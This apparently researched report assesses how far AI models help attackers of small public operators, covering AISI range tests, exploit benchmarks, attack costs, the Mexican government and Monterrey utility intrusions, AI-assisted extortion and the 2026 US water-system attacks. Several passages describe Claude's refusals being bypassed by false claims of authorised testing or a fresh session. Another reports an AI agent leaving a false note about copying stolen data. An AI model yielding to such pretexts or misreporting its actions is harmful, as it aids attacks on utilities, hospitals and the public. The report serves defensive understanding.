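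Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. The range had automated security controls but no security team responding to the intruder. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they still had no login details. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside the network and from inside it separately.

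AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking, so a member of the public using the released version would get less help than AISI did. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating.

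Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, show a similar rise. One of its test suites, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to carry out an attack from start to finish. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on it at the end of 2025. Mythos Preview scored 29% in the spring. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

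Irregular also runs a suite in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, so the results don't depend on how realistic a simulation is. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges Irregular rates as hard, up from 17%, but none in the top category, "Elite".

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker without a stolen password usually needs to know of a vulnerability and have an exploit for it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separately examines how well AI finds vulnerabilities and how well it writes exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early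 comparisons had found the two models equal, partly because the testers used an older version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests.

Epoch AI was less sure about AI's ability to find flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after selected companies got access to Mythos Preview. But those companies had also begun searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use from Anthropic. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

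A piece of free software provides a better comparison, because AI tools had already checked it repeatedly and the easy discoveries were gone. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. The new model's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, both of which save human experts time.

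For small operators, the jump in exploit writing probably matters more than any gain in finding flaws, because an attacker doesn't need a new flaw to break into a utility that is months behind on patches. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like these became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. Finding flaws matters more for little-used products such as municipal billing packages. If older models were already good at it, obscurity was already becoming a weaker protection for these products before Mythos Preview appeared.

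### How long the strongest abilities stay restricted

The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and can monitor users, refuse requests and ban accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it after release. Developers of closed models can therefore control access to a new ability for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

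AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time of testing was GLM-5.2, released in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the short exercises and Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the ranges. AISI gives the comparison on ranges less weight because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The institute also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

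The next open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out as a hosted service in July, with the download due later that month. In the joint assessment, it finished The Last Ones in one of 10 runs, about three months after Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so. On average it reached step 17, about as far as Opus 4.6 had five months earlier, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. CAISI also tested it on 41 real flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

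If a lag of four to seven months also applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. These dates are calculated from the lag and are not an AISI forecast. The lag could lengthen if open-weight developers struggle to get computing power, or shorten, as it did in 2026.

An attacker interested in small operators may not need to wait. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

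1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts on the same network are not really independent, because the model may get stuck at the same point each time. But a criminal who doesn't care which town pays can attack 10 similar networks once each and expect one success on average. An unreliable model is therefore much more useful against many weak targets than against one chosen victim.

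Criminals can also get some access to closed models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC attributes attackers' falling costs largely to ready-made attack software, which they use with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

### What an attempt costs

AISI has published costs for both of its company ranges. The Last Ones figures are the cost of a run that uses the full 100 million tokens, whether or not the model finishes. The Zero Energy figures are the median cost of successful runs.

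| Model | Range | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | The Last Ones | $1.19 per run | Did less well than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | $46 per run | Reached step 11 of 32 on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | $85 per run | Reached step 16 of 32 on average |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | $429 per success | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
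| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | $168 per success | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

Failed runs raise the cost of each success. A model that costs $85 a run and succeeds one time in 10 costs $850 per success, about five times the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on a harder network. Low prices matter more for simple work that a cheap model can do reliably. On exercises that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, but an attacker who rents computers to run an open-weight model might pay more or less.

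Attacks by the most capable models are also quickly becoming faster and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Time and cost both fell by about 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Those figures made headlines but are far from typical.

On a computing platform that AISI had built for its own use, a leading model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. It had to combine five separate steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. AISI spent less than £150 on tokens for that discovery and less than £1,000 on tokens for the whole project.

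The invented example of a town facing a $50,000 ransom assumed that AI would cost $400 per attack. The result on Zero Energy, which is better defended than most town halls, suggests that this is enough for the technical work. But the example also included 20 hours of human labour, and none of these tests measures how much of that labour is still needed. Like the $0.70 for the ransomware prototype, the published costs cover only the use of the model. They exclude human labour and whatever it takes to obtain a capable model without safeguards. If the rest of the work still takes most of an attacker's time, even cheaper tokens will make little difference.

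### People with and without AI

Tests of AI alone can't show how much a particular person gains from using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses a better design. It compares novices who can use several AI models with novices who have none, and compares both groups with human experts and with AI models working alone. The difference between the two novice groups is the uplift. The experts' scores show how much of the skill gap AI has closed, and the scores of AI alone show whether the novices added to the AI's performance or reduced it. The study used tasks that people can do on a computer, so a similar trial of hacking would be practical.

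The closest cybersecurity study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), examines how beginners learn to solve hacking-contest puzzles with AI, using both numerical data and participants' own accounts. Contest puzzles always have a solution, and a person who learns faster with AI can't necessarily break into a hospital. No researchers appear to have published a controlled study of how much AI helps either beginners or experts attack operational technology (OT). The common claim that AI can turn a novice into a capable attacker of water plants therefore has no direct experimental support.

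Tests of AI working alone offer some indirect evidence that it adds to an attacker's ability. If a model can take over a network when given only a goal, a beginner with the same model and setup should be able to do so too. But that setup is a lot to assume, because AISI's staff arranged the tools, gave the model access to the network and removed the safeguards. A beginner would have to do all of that or buy it from someone else. Experts may also gain, because they can help a model past the point where it would have stalled. A model's score alone may therefore understate what an expert and a model can do together.

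### From a range to a small operator

AISI cautions that its older ranges are easier targets than many real networks because nobody is defending them and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. This is a strong reason to doubt that the same success rates would hold against a bank, but a much weaker reason to doubt it for a town hall or small hospital where nobody reads the alarms at night. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy is well within the length of a weekend. AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview tests that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business systems once it had access to the network, and many small operators fit that description. AISI's caution applies more to those that pay a managed detection and response firm to watch their systems, since their networks are less like the range.

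The phrase "once it had access" leaves out an important part of an attack, which is getting into the network. The Last Ones starts inside the network, and the setup error made the starting point of Zero Energy unclear. Getting in took little skill in the 2023 takeovers of exposed water-system controllers, but it may be the harder part at an operator that has closed its remote connections and trained its staff to recognise fraudulent emails.

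Tests on these ranges also end before any harm is done. A criminal who has taken over a hospital's office network has done most of the technical work of a ransomware attack, so results on company networks are fairly informative about ransomware. Range results are less informative about attacks on pumps and valves, because plants use controllers of different makes and ages. An integrator may have programmed them for that site alone and left little documentation that an outsider could find. A tester can reset a simulated plant after a failed run, but at a real plant a wrong command may trip a safety device or alert the operator before the attacker has learned how the process works. Three successes in 10 attempts on Cooling Tower may therefore overstate the chance that a precise attack, such as holding a chemical dose at a chosen level, would succeed at a real plant.

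Cruder attacks do not need that precision. An intruder who only wants disruption may count a stopped pump as a success, even if it stopped by mistake.

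## What has AI done in documented attacks on public services?

Real attacks provide evidence that cyber ranges cannot, because the attackers choose their own targets and face networks that nobody built for a test. Investigators usually see only part of what happened, however, so this evidence is less complete. Outside the 2026 attacks on American water systems, the best-documented case is a campaign against Mexican public bodies that reached a large water utility.

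### The Mexican campaign

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used two commercial AI services, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, to help break into several Mexican government networks. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the campaign when it recovered material from servers the attacker controlled. Gambit counted nine government agencies among the victims, and Live Science reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that figure, if correct, must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

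A second security firm, Trend Micro, saw the attacker's records. *Vibe Hacking* describes a server that the attacker had left open by mistake, with logs of the conversations with Claude. The logs cover intrusions at six government bodies between 27 December and 4 January, and Trend Micro matched them to the campaign that Gambit had described. This makes the campaign hard to doubt, though its size is less certain. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations plus the utility. Accounts differ on whether the attacker was one person or a small group.

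The attacker used Claude as an assistant, supervising it closely and interrupting to correct it when it went off course. Claude searched files for passwords, wrote programs for particular tasks and kept notes on each victim so that it could resume unfinished work. It frequently refused requests that named a government target, but the attacker eventually got past the refusals by describing the work as an authorised security test. Some intrusions went no further because the victims had secured their networks well and Claude could find no way through. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, according to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*.

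Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to help examine the intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly attack programs written by AI. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude survey it. Without being told to look for industrial equipment, Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the operational technology (OT) and classified it as a valuable target. Claude then tried many likely passwords on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the OT.

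Claude did most of the technical work, while the GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. One of Claude's programs had 17,000 lines and 49 parts, all based on publicly known techniques. Claude revised it whenever something failed. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of programming to hours.

The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment, so Claude may well have pointed out a target that the attacker would otherwise have missed. Dragos considers this important because far more attackers know how to break into office networks than into operational technology (OT). After finding the server, the attacker would still have needed a working password and some understanding of the plant to disrupt the water supply, and may not have wanted to disrupt it. The attacker could also have been an experienced intruder despite being unfamiliar with industrial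 equipment.

Monterrey's metropolitan area has more than five million people, so its utility is not small. The attempt there failed because one login page did not have an easily guessed password. Claude's guesses included default passwords, which the American water systems that lost control of equipment in 2023 had left in place. The same attempt might have succeeded at a utility like those.

### Malware that did not work

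ZionSiphon is a program apparently designed to sabotage Israeli water treatment and desalination plants by changing chlorine levels and water pressure. A sample surfaced on 29 June 2025, five days after a war between Israel and Iran ended (The Hacker News, 2026). The security firm Darktrace published an analysis in April 2026. Sivesind (2026) saw the discovery as a sign that the shift from digital disruption to physical destruction was accelerating.

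Dragos had examined the same program in March and concluded that it was no threat. An error makes ZionSiphon's check for an Israeli location fail, so it never activates. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* reports that correcting the error would not be enough, because the program looks for desalination software under names that do not exist and tries to change chlorine settings in files that do not exist either. Dragos thinks an AI model guessed these names. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* also found that the file names looked invented and resembled the generic output of an AI model. Dragos estimates that a working version would require months of research and probably a separate intrusion at the intended plant.

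Jimmy Wylie, the Dragos analyst who studied the program, called it "hype", according to CyberScoop's *Dragos*. He objected partly because water utilities have little time for security, and he wanted them to spend it on groups such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that has repeatedly broken into American infrastructure. Dragos says fewer than 10 publicly known malware samples can threaten industrial control systems.

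Darktrace claimed less than some of the coverage did. It said that even an unfinished ZionSiphon was evidence of growing experimentation with malware for industrial equipment, according to SecurityWeek. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* described the design as coherent and deliberate but unlikely to change what happens in most plants. These firms agree that somebody wanted to sabotage water plants and that this program could not do it. Wylie's advice is sound for a utility with one employee, because dealing with ZionSiphon would take time away from replacing default passwords.

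ZionSiphon's failure is only limited reassurance about AI, since the sample dates from mid-2025 and models have become much better at programming since. But better programming alone would not have solved the malware's main problem, which is that its author seems to have had no information about a real plant. No model can reliably guess the names of files on a computer it has never examined. In Monterrey, Claude could inspect the utility's network. AI is likely to help more with an attack on OT once the attacker is inside and can supply it with real information.

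### Extortion and ransomware

Attackers who wanted data or money got further. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data, including patient records and bank details, rather than locking the victims' systems. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher.

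In one campaign, a criminal used Claude to scan thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, help steal passwords, disguise malicious programs and sort the stolen data. The criminal gave Claude a list of preferred methods and falsely claimed to be doing authorised security testing, but left many decisions to Claude, including which data to take. The choice of victims depended largely on which weak systems the scans found, so a small operator can become a victim without anyone having singled it out.

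Claude also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned their budgets and the regulations that applied to them. Herley argues that attackers struggle to tell which victims are worth the effort. In this campaign the criminal could break in first and have AI read the accounts afterwards, so a badly chosen victim wasted less effort. Some of the experts consulted by Murray and colleagues doubted that AI would help much with ransom negotiations. Anthropic does not say whether any victim paid, so it is unclear from this campaign whether they were right.

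Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account. The company did not name the victims, and the ransom notes and other documents it published are simulations. Expert Insights' *Anthropic* notes that the company did not share the malware or the prompts that got past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's report also does not state whether any hospital or emergency service had to interrupt its work.

In September 2026, ransomware attackers linked the separate networks of a group of British schools, reached 50 computers and locked 37 of them, according to *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compro* (Coker, 2026). They also stole about 40 financial files. Investigators from the security firm Bitdefender could not determine how the attackers got in.

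Bitdefender inferred from the attackers' behaviour that an AI model was involved, but never saw one at work. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu explains that when a command failed, the next version arrived 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attackers had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. The attackers took minutes to move on to a new task, which suggests that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. Some commands also contained mistakes typical of a model working from memory. This is good circumstantial evidence, but Baciu could not identify the model or rule out that a person was copying its suggestions by hand.

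Even with AI, the whole attack took nine days from the first recorded activity to the encryption, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day on AISI's hardest range. Somebody watching the schools' networks would have had time to intervene. Linking separate networks is also a rare change, and Baciu notes that it is easy to detect.

A suspected ransomware operator used Claude in intrusions at six organisations in late June 2026, Gambit found, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. At an Australian energy utility, Claude accidentally made the firewall unreachable while trying to change its settings. At another victim, Claude refused to continue because it had no confirmation that the organisation had authorised the work, but it complied after the operator started a new session and claimed to have permission.

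The attackers seem to have supervised AI less in a campaign against energy companies the following month. Paubox reports that suspected state-linked operators used AI agents to hijack 85 user accounts and extract more than 2,500 personnel records in four days, then moved on to suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Researchers called the campaign "near-autonomous".

There is little public evidence that AI was used in a 2026 attack on a particular hospital. The closest case is the Mexican campaign, where SOCRadar lists Mexico City's health department among the victims and Check Point says the attacker reached patient files. Theft of such files can expose patients to fraud or blackmail without interrupting their treatment.

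### How reliable are these reports?

An AI developer can read an attacker's requests but may never learn what happened to the victim. A firm that investigates the victim's computers, as Bitdefender did at the schools, can see what happened there but not what the attacker asked the AI to do. Gambit and Trend Micro could see the attacker's side of the Mexican campaign because the attacker left it unprotected. The most detailed accounts may therefore describe unusually careless attackers.

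An attacker's own records can be wrong when AI wrote them. Paubox reports that in one ransomware attack run by an AI agent, the agent left a note claiming that it had copied the stolen data elsewhere, but investigators found no evidence that it had. The counts of stolen records in Mexico are less convincing because the victims have not confirmed them. The agencies that denied a breach had reputations to protect, so their denials do not settle the matter either.

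Anthropic has the largest published set of cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users (560) had Claude help write malware, while only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Far more users therefore used AI to prepare attacks than to carry them out.

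The share of accounts rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The rating is Anthropic's own sum of scores for the threat posed by the user, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential harm, and it does not predict whether an attack would succeed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the percentages may not apply to all the accounts Anthropic banned, let alone to attackers who use other companies' models.

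The organisations that publish these cases also have something to sell. Gambit announced $61 million in funding the week before its findings became public, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Dragos recommends more monitoring of OT networks and advertises its own product on the page that offers its Monterrey report. Anthropic's reports show its own safeguards failing, but according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025), such openness wins the company credibility with business customers.

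Dragos's account of Monterrey is more credible because the company has made statements that go against its commercial interest. Dragos could have used ZionSiphon to frighten water utilities into buying protection, but told them to ignore it. It also says it does not currently see autonomous AI attacking and disrupting industrial equipment.

Published cases almost certainly miss many attacks in which AI played a part. Investigators often recognise AI-written programs by their long explanatory comments or emoji, which a careful attacker can delete. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no records with the model's developer. Attacks on small operators are especially likely to be missed. Bitdefender needed precise records of the attackers' commands to detect AI at the schools, and a town hall without security staff may not keep such records or have anyone to examine them.

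Broad statistics can obscure how much AI contributed to attacks. In the CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, "linked" could mean that a chatbot corrected the spelling of a fraudulent email or that an agent ran the whole intrusion. These have very different consequences for a small operator.

### New abilities, or old ones used faster?

In most of these cases, AI helped attackers do familiar things more quickly. The security firm Sophos (2026) describes a criminal whose AI agents developed more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, reducing weeks of work to days. The criminal later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. The methods were not new, and Sophos concludes that AI is changing the speed of intrusions more than their fundamentals. Baciu found nothing in the attack on the schools that required skill or money the attackers lacked.

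People also remained involved. CyberScoop reported that in a ransomware attack investigated by the security firm Sysdig, a person set up the servers and chose the victim before an AI agent diagnosed and corrected a failure in 31 seconds.

The strongest candidate for a new ability is a case reported by Google. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) describes the first time Google found a criminal group using an exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The exploit targeted a previously unknown flaw. Criminals used such flaws long before AI, so this was not new to the world, though it may have been new to that group. Likewise, experts have always been able to recognise a server that leads to industrial equipment, but the Monterrey attacker apparently could not have done so alone.

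Evidence that AI lets more people carry out attacks is weaker. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) concludes from the Monterrey intrusion that AI increases the number of attackers who can target OT. Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude during live intrusions. But nobody has publicly identified the Mexican attacker or the extortionist Anthropic reported, so it is unclear what either could have done without AI. A rise in banned accounts may also mean only that existing criminals have started using AI.

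All these attackers used weaker AI models than those now available. Live Science names GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, as one of the models used in the Mexican campaign, and the intruder at the Australian utility used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failures in Mexico and Australia are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with GPT-6.2 Astra if its safeguards did not stop the attack.

WaterISAC also warns that faster attacks leave utilities less time between the first break-in and possible disruption. That is a serious loss for a utility with somebody ready to respond, but it matters less at a town hall where nobody would have noticed a slow attack either. For the least protected organisations, how many people can and want to attack them matters more than how fast each attacker works.

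## What happened in the 2026 attacks on American water systems, and was AI involved?

In the last week of July 2026, attackers disrupted water systems in several American states, and many of the victims were small towns. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, could not recall another occasion when attacks had affected the operations of so many targets at once. Three weeks later, federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write programs for attacking similar equipment. News coverage often conflated the two events, but no public evidence shows that AI played a part in the July attacks.

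### From the April warning to the July attacks

The United States began air strikes on Iran in February. On 7 April, the FBI, CISA and four other federal agencies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which warned that a group affiliated with Iran was attacking PLCs exposed to the internet. Since at least March, the group had disrupted equipment at local governments, water utilities and energy companies, and some victims had lost money. The agencies thought the attacks had escalated in response to the war.

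They compared the activity with a campaign that began in November 2023. In that campaign, CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), compromised at least 75 devices. At a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the attackers made the equipment display anti-Israel messages.

The FBI, CISA and their partners updated the warning on 22 July to report that attackers had loaded an altered control program onto a PLC at one victim. The equipment kept working, but the new program overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a system could become unsafe without its operators knowing. In the hilltop-tank example, this would mean removing both the limit that stops the pump when the tank is full and the alarm that reports an overflow. The update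 also added Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly others to a list of targeted manufacturers that had included only Rockwell Automation.

The update came out on a Wednesday, and the attacks on Minnesota began on the following Sunday, 26 July. A utility that read it immediately had two full working days to find and disconnect its exposed equipment. A manager with one plant operator and an outside contractor would have struggled to do that in time.

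Attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The small city of Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night and officials told residents to boil their water. Michigan and New Jersey also had outages.

On 30 July, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported that utilities in at least seven states had suffered incidents since 27 July. The attackers had locked operators out of the PLCs, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment and, in some cases, could not control it. Some utilities lost water pressure, and some had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so a failed pump can lead to an order to boil water. In Minnesota, however,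 officials saw no sign that any supply had become unsafe to drink, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026).

The damage depended on what the PLC did. A utility that lost a PLC used only for monitoring could no longer see a tank level or flow rate, but its pumps kept running. If the PLC controlled a pump, the pump might stop. The FBI and EPA also found that utilities able to switch to manual operation suffered less damage.

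### How many systems did the attackers reach?

The number of affected states rose in early August. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) relied on unnamed sources for its figure, and no federal agency seems to have published a list of the affected states.

Counts of individual systems are harder to compare. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, combined press reports with analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper lists 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama, a total of 51 in five states. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces these figures. If attackers did reach 12 states, the count is missing attacks in at least seven of them.

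CISA gave the first federal figure in late August. It had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The headline overstates the figure, because one utility can own several exposed systems. An attacker can also target a system without disrupting it. The figure covers all of July, including the weeks before the Minnesota attacks. Even if each exposed system belonged to a different utility, the total would be less than 0.1% of the country's more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems.

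It isn't clear why Minnesota had so many of the known victims. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had set up similar networks for several victims, which may have let the attackers reuse a successful attack on other customers. A shared contractor could explain a cluster in one state, though neither agency says this happened in Minnesota. Minnesota may also have looked harder for victims than other states did, or disclosed more of them.

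KPRC AM 950's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026), published on 23 November, is probably a late account of the FBI and EPA warning of 30 July rather than evidence of a second wave of attacks. It describes an FBI warning about attacks in at least seven states that had caused pressure loss and flooding. Those details match the July warning, and the article does not mention any attack after the summer.

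### One morning in Braham

On Monday 27 July, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant was not working. Crews took the plant offline while they looked for the cause, and the city asked residents to use less water. Staff then took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to McLaughlin. City officials learned that the failure was part of a coordinated attack only after they contacted the state's IT teams.

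Water kept reaching homes because the city had a supply stored in a tank. A treatment plant does not have to run continuously, since the town draws its water from the tank the plant fills. If each resident used 100 gallons a day, Braham would need about 7,000 gallons an hour on average. At that rate, a hypothetical 100,000-gallon tank would last about 14 hours, or longer if people used less.

Braham did not stop the attack, but it came through well because it had stored water, its staff could run the pump by hand, and the fault soon became apparent. The altered program described in the 22 July update would have been harder to deal with, because staff would have no reason to take manual control of a pump that appeared to work normally.

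"It's not Braham in particular that's being targeted," Nate George, the mayor, told McLaughlin. He blamed internet access points and vulnerable technology. Such an attack is scalable in Herley's terms because the same factory password works on every controller whose owner never changed it, so the city's small size did not protect it.

### Was it Iran?

Officials suspected Iran from the start, but many headlines went further than the government's formal position. Federal agencies blame an Iranian-affiliated group for the disruptions described in the April warning and its 22 July update. In their 30 July warning about the attacks that began in Minnesota, the FBI and EPA named no country. Authorities were still trying to find the source that day, according to the Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). On 12 August,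 McLaughlin reported that the government still hadn't officially said who was responsible. It appears not to have formally and publicly blamed anyone since.

American and state officials went further in less formal statements, and by 31 July had told reporters that Iranian hackers were probably responsible. A photo caption in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) says that US intelligence agencies blame the IRGC for the Minnesota campaign. An unnamed cybersecurity expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the activity to the IRGC, and described the attacks as opportunistic but "almost certainly a result of the war". Outsiders cannot check this intelligence.

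Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, set out the public case against Iran in PBS's *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*, saying she would be "shocked" if it was not behind the attacks. Investigators ask whether they have recently seen similar targeting and who has a motive. The agencies had warned about Iranian attacks on PLCs only a week earlier, and Iran was at war with the United States. The FBI and EPA also reported no ransom demand, which makes an ordinary criminal gang less likely.

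Some details make it less certain that the same group was responsible. The July attackers targeted different Rockwell product lines from those listed in the 22 July update. They mostly locked operators out, which any utility would soon notice, whereas the earlier attackers had made subtler changes that hid danger from operators. The methods did overlap, because one organisation reported altered control programs at several sites in July. The same group may have chosen a quicker method that would attract more attention. But the equipment was so poorly protected that an imitator could also have attacked it after reading about the earlier attacks in the government's warnings.

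Accounts differ on whether anyone claimed responsibility for the attacks. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* says that CyberAv3ngers did, whereas McLaughlin reported that neither the Iranian government nor the well-known Iranian groups had. The claim may have come after McLaughlin's article. Even so, it would be weak evidence that CyberAv3ngers carried out the attacks, because such groups exaggerate their successes for publicity, according to CSIS.

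The sanctions America imposed on Iranian hackers on 24 August do not settle the question either. *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Treasury accused the men of working for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, which is separate from the IRGC. The allegations concern espionage, data theft and earlier break-ins, not the July water attacks.

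Iran remains the most likely culprit because it has a motive and recently attacked the same type of equipment. If Iran was responsible, the towns' lack of money did not protect them. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that besides frightening the public, Iran may have wanted to show that it could cut off water to military sites and data centres, and to weaken trust in the government during a war that divides the country.

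### The British power plant

On 22 August the Telegraph reported that Iran-linked hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. Nobody lost power. The British government confirmed an incident at what it called a small-scale energy generator and said there had been no risk to the wider energy system, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* points out that the government has not formally blamed anyone.

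Most of the coverage relies on the Telegraph's reporting, and official sources have added very little, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026). The Financial Times also attributed the attack to Iran-linked hackers, and the government briefed the heads of energy companies on protecting their sites, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*. The briefing shows that ministers took the threat seriously, but it is not evidence of who carried out the attack.

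Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks has "medium confidence" that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents, according to *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026). That is one outside expert's judgement, and Mueller also said that the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached were still unknown. Greig mentions reports that the British incident involved an unsecured PLC. If so, the plant had a weakness much like those in Minnesota, but unsecured PLCs are too common for this to identify the attacker.

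Mueller called the British case a "major escalation" because an intruder who reached the controls of a turbine or boiler could endanger people. The four-day shutdown was much longer than Braham's outage, but its length may be a poor measure of the damage. The owner may have kept the plant closed while checking that it was safe to restart. The wider grid could easily do without the plant, whereas a town with one treatment plant has no similar network to supply its water.

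### What the August warning says about AI

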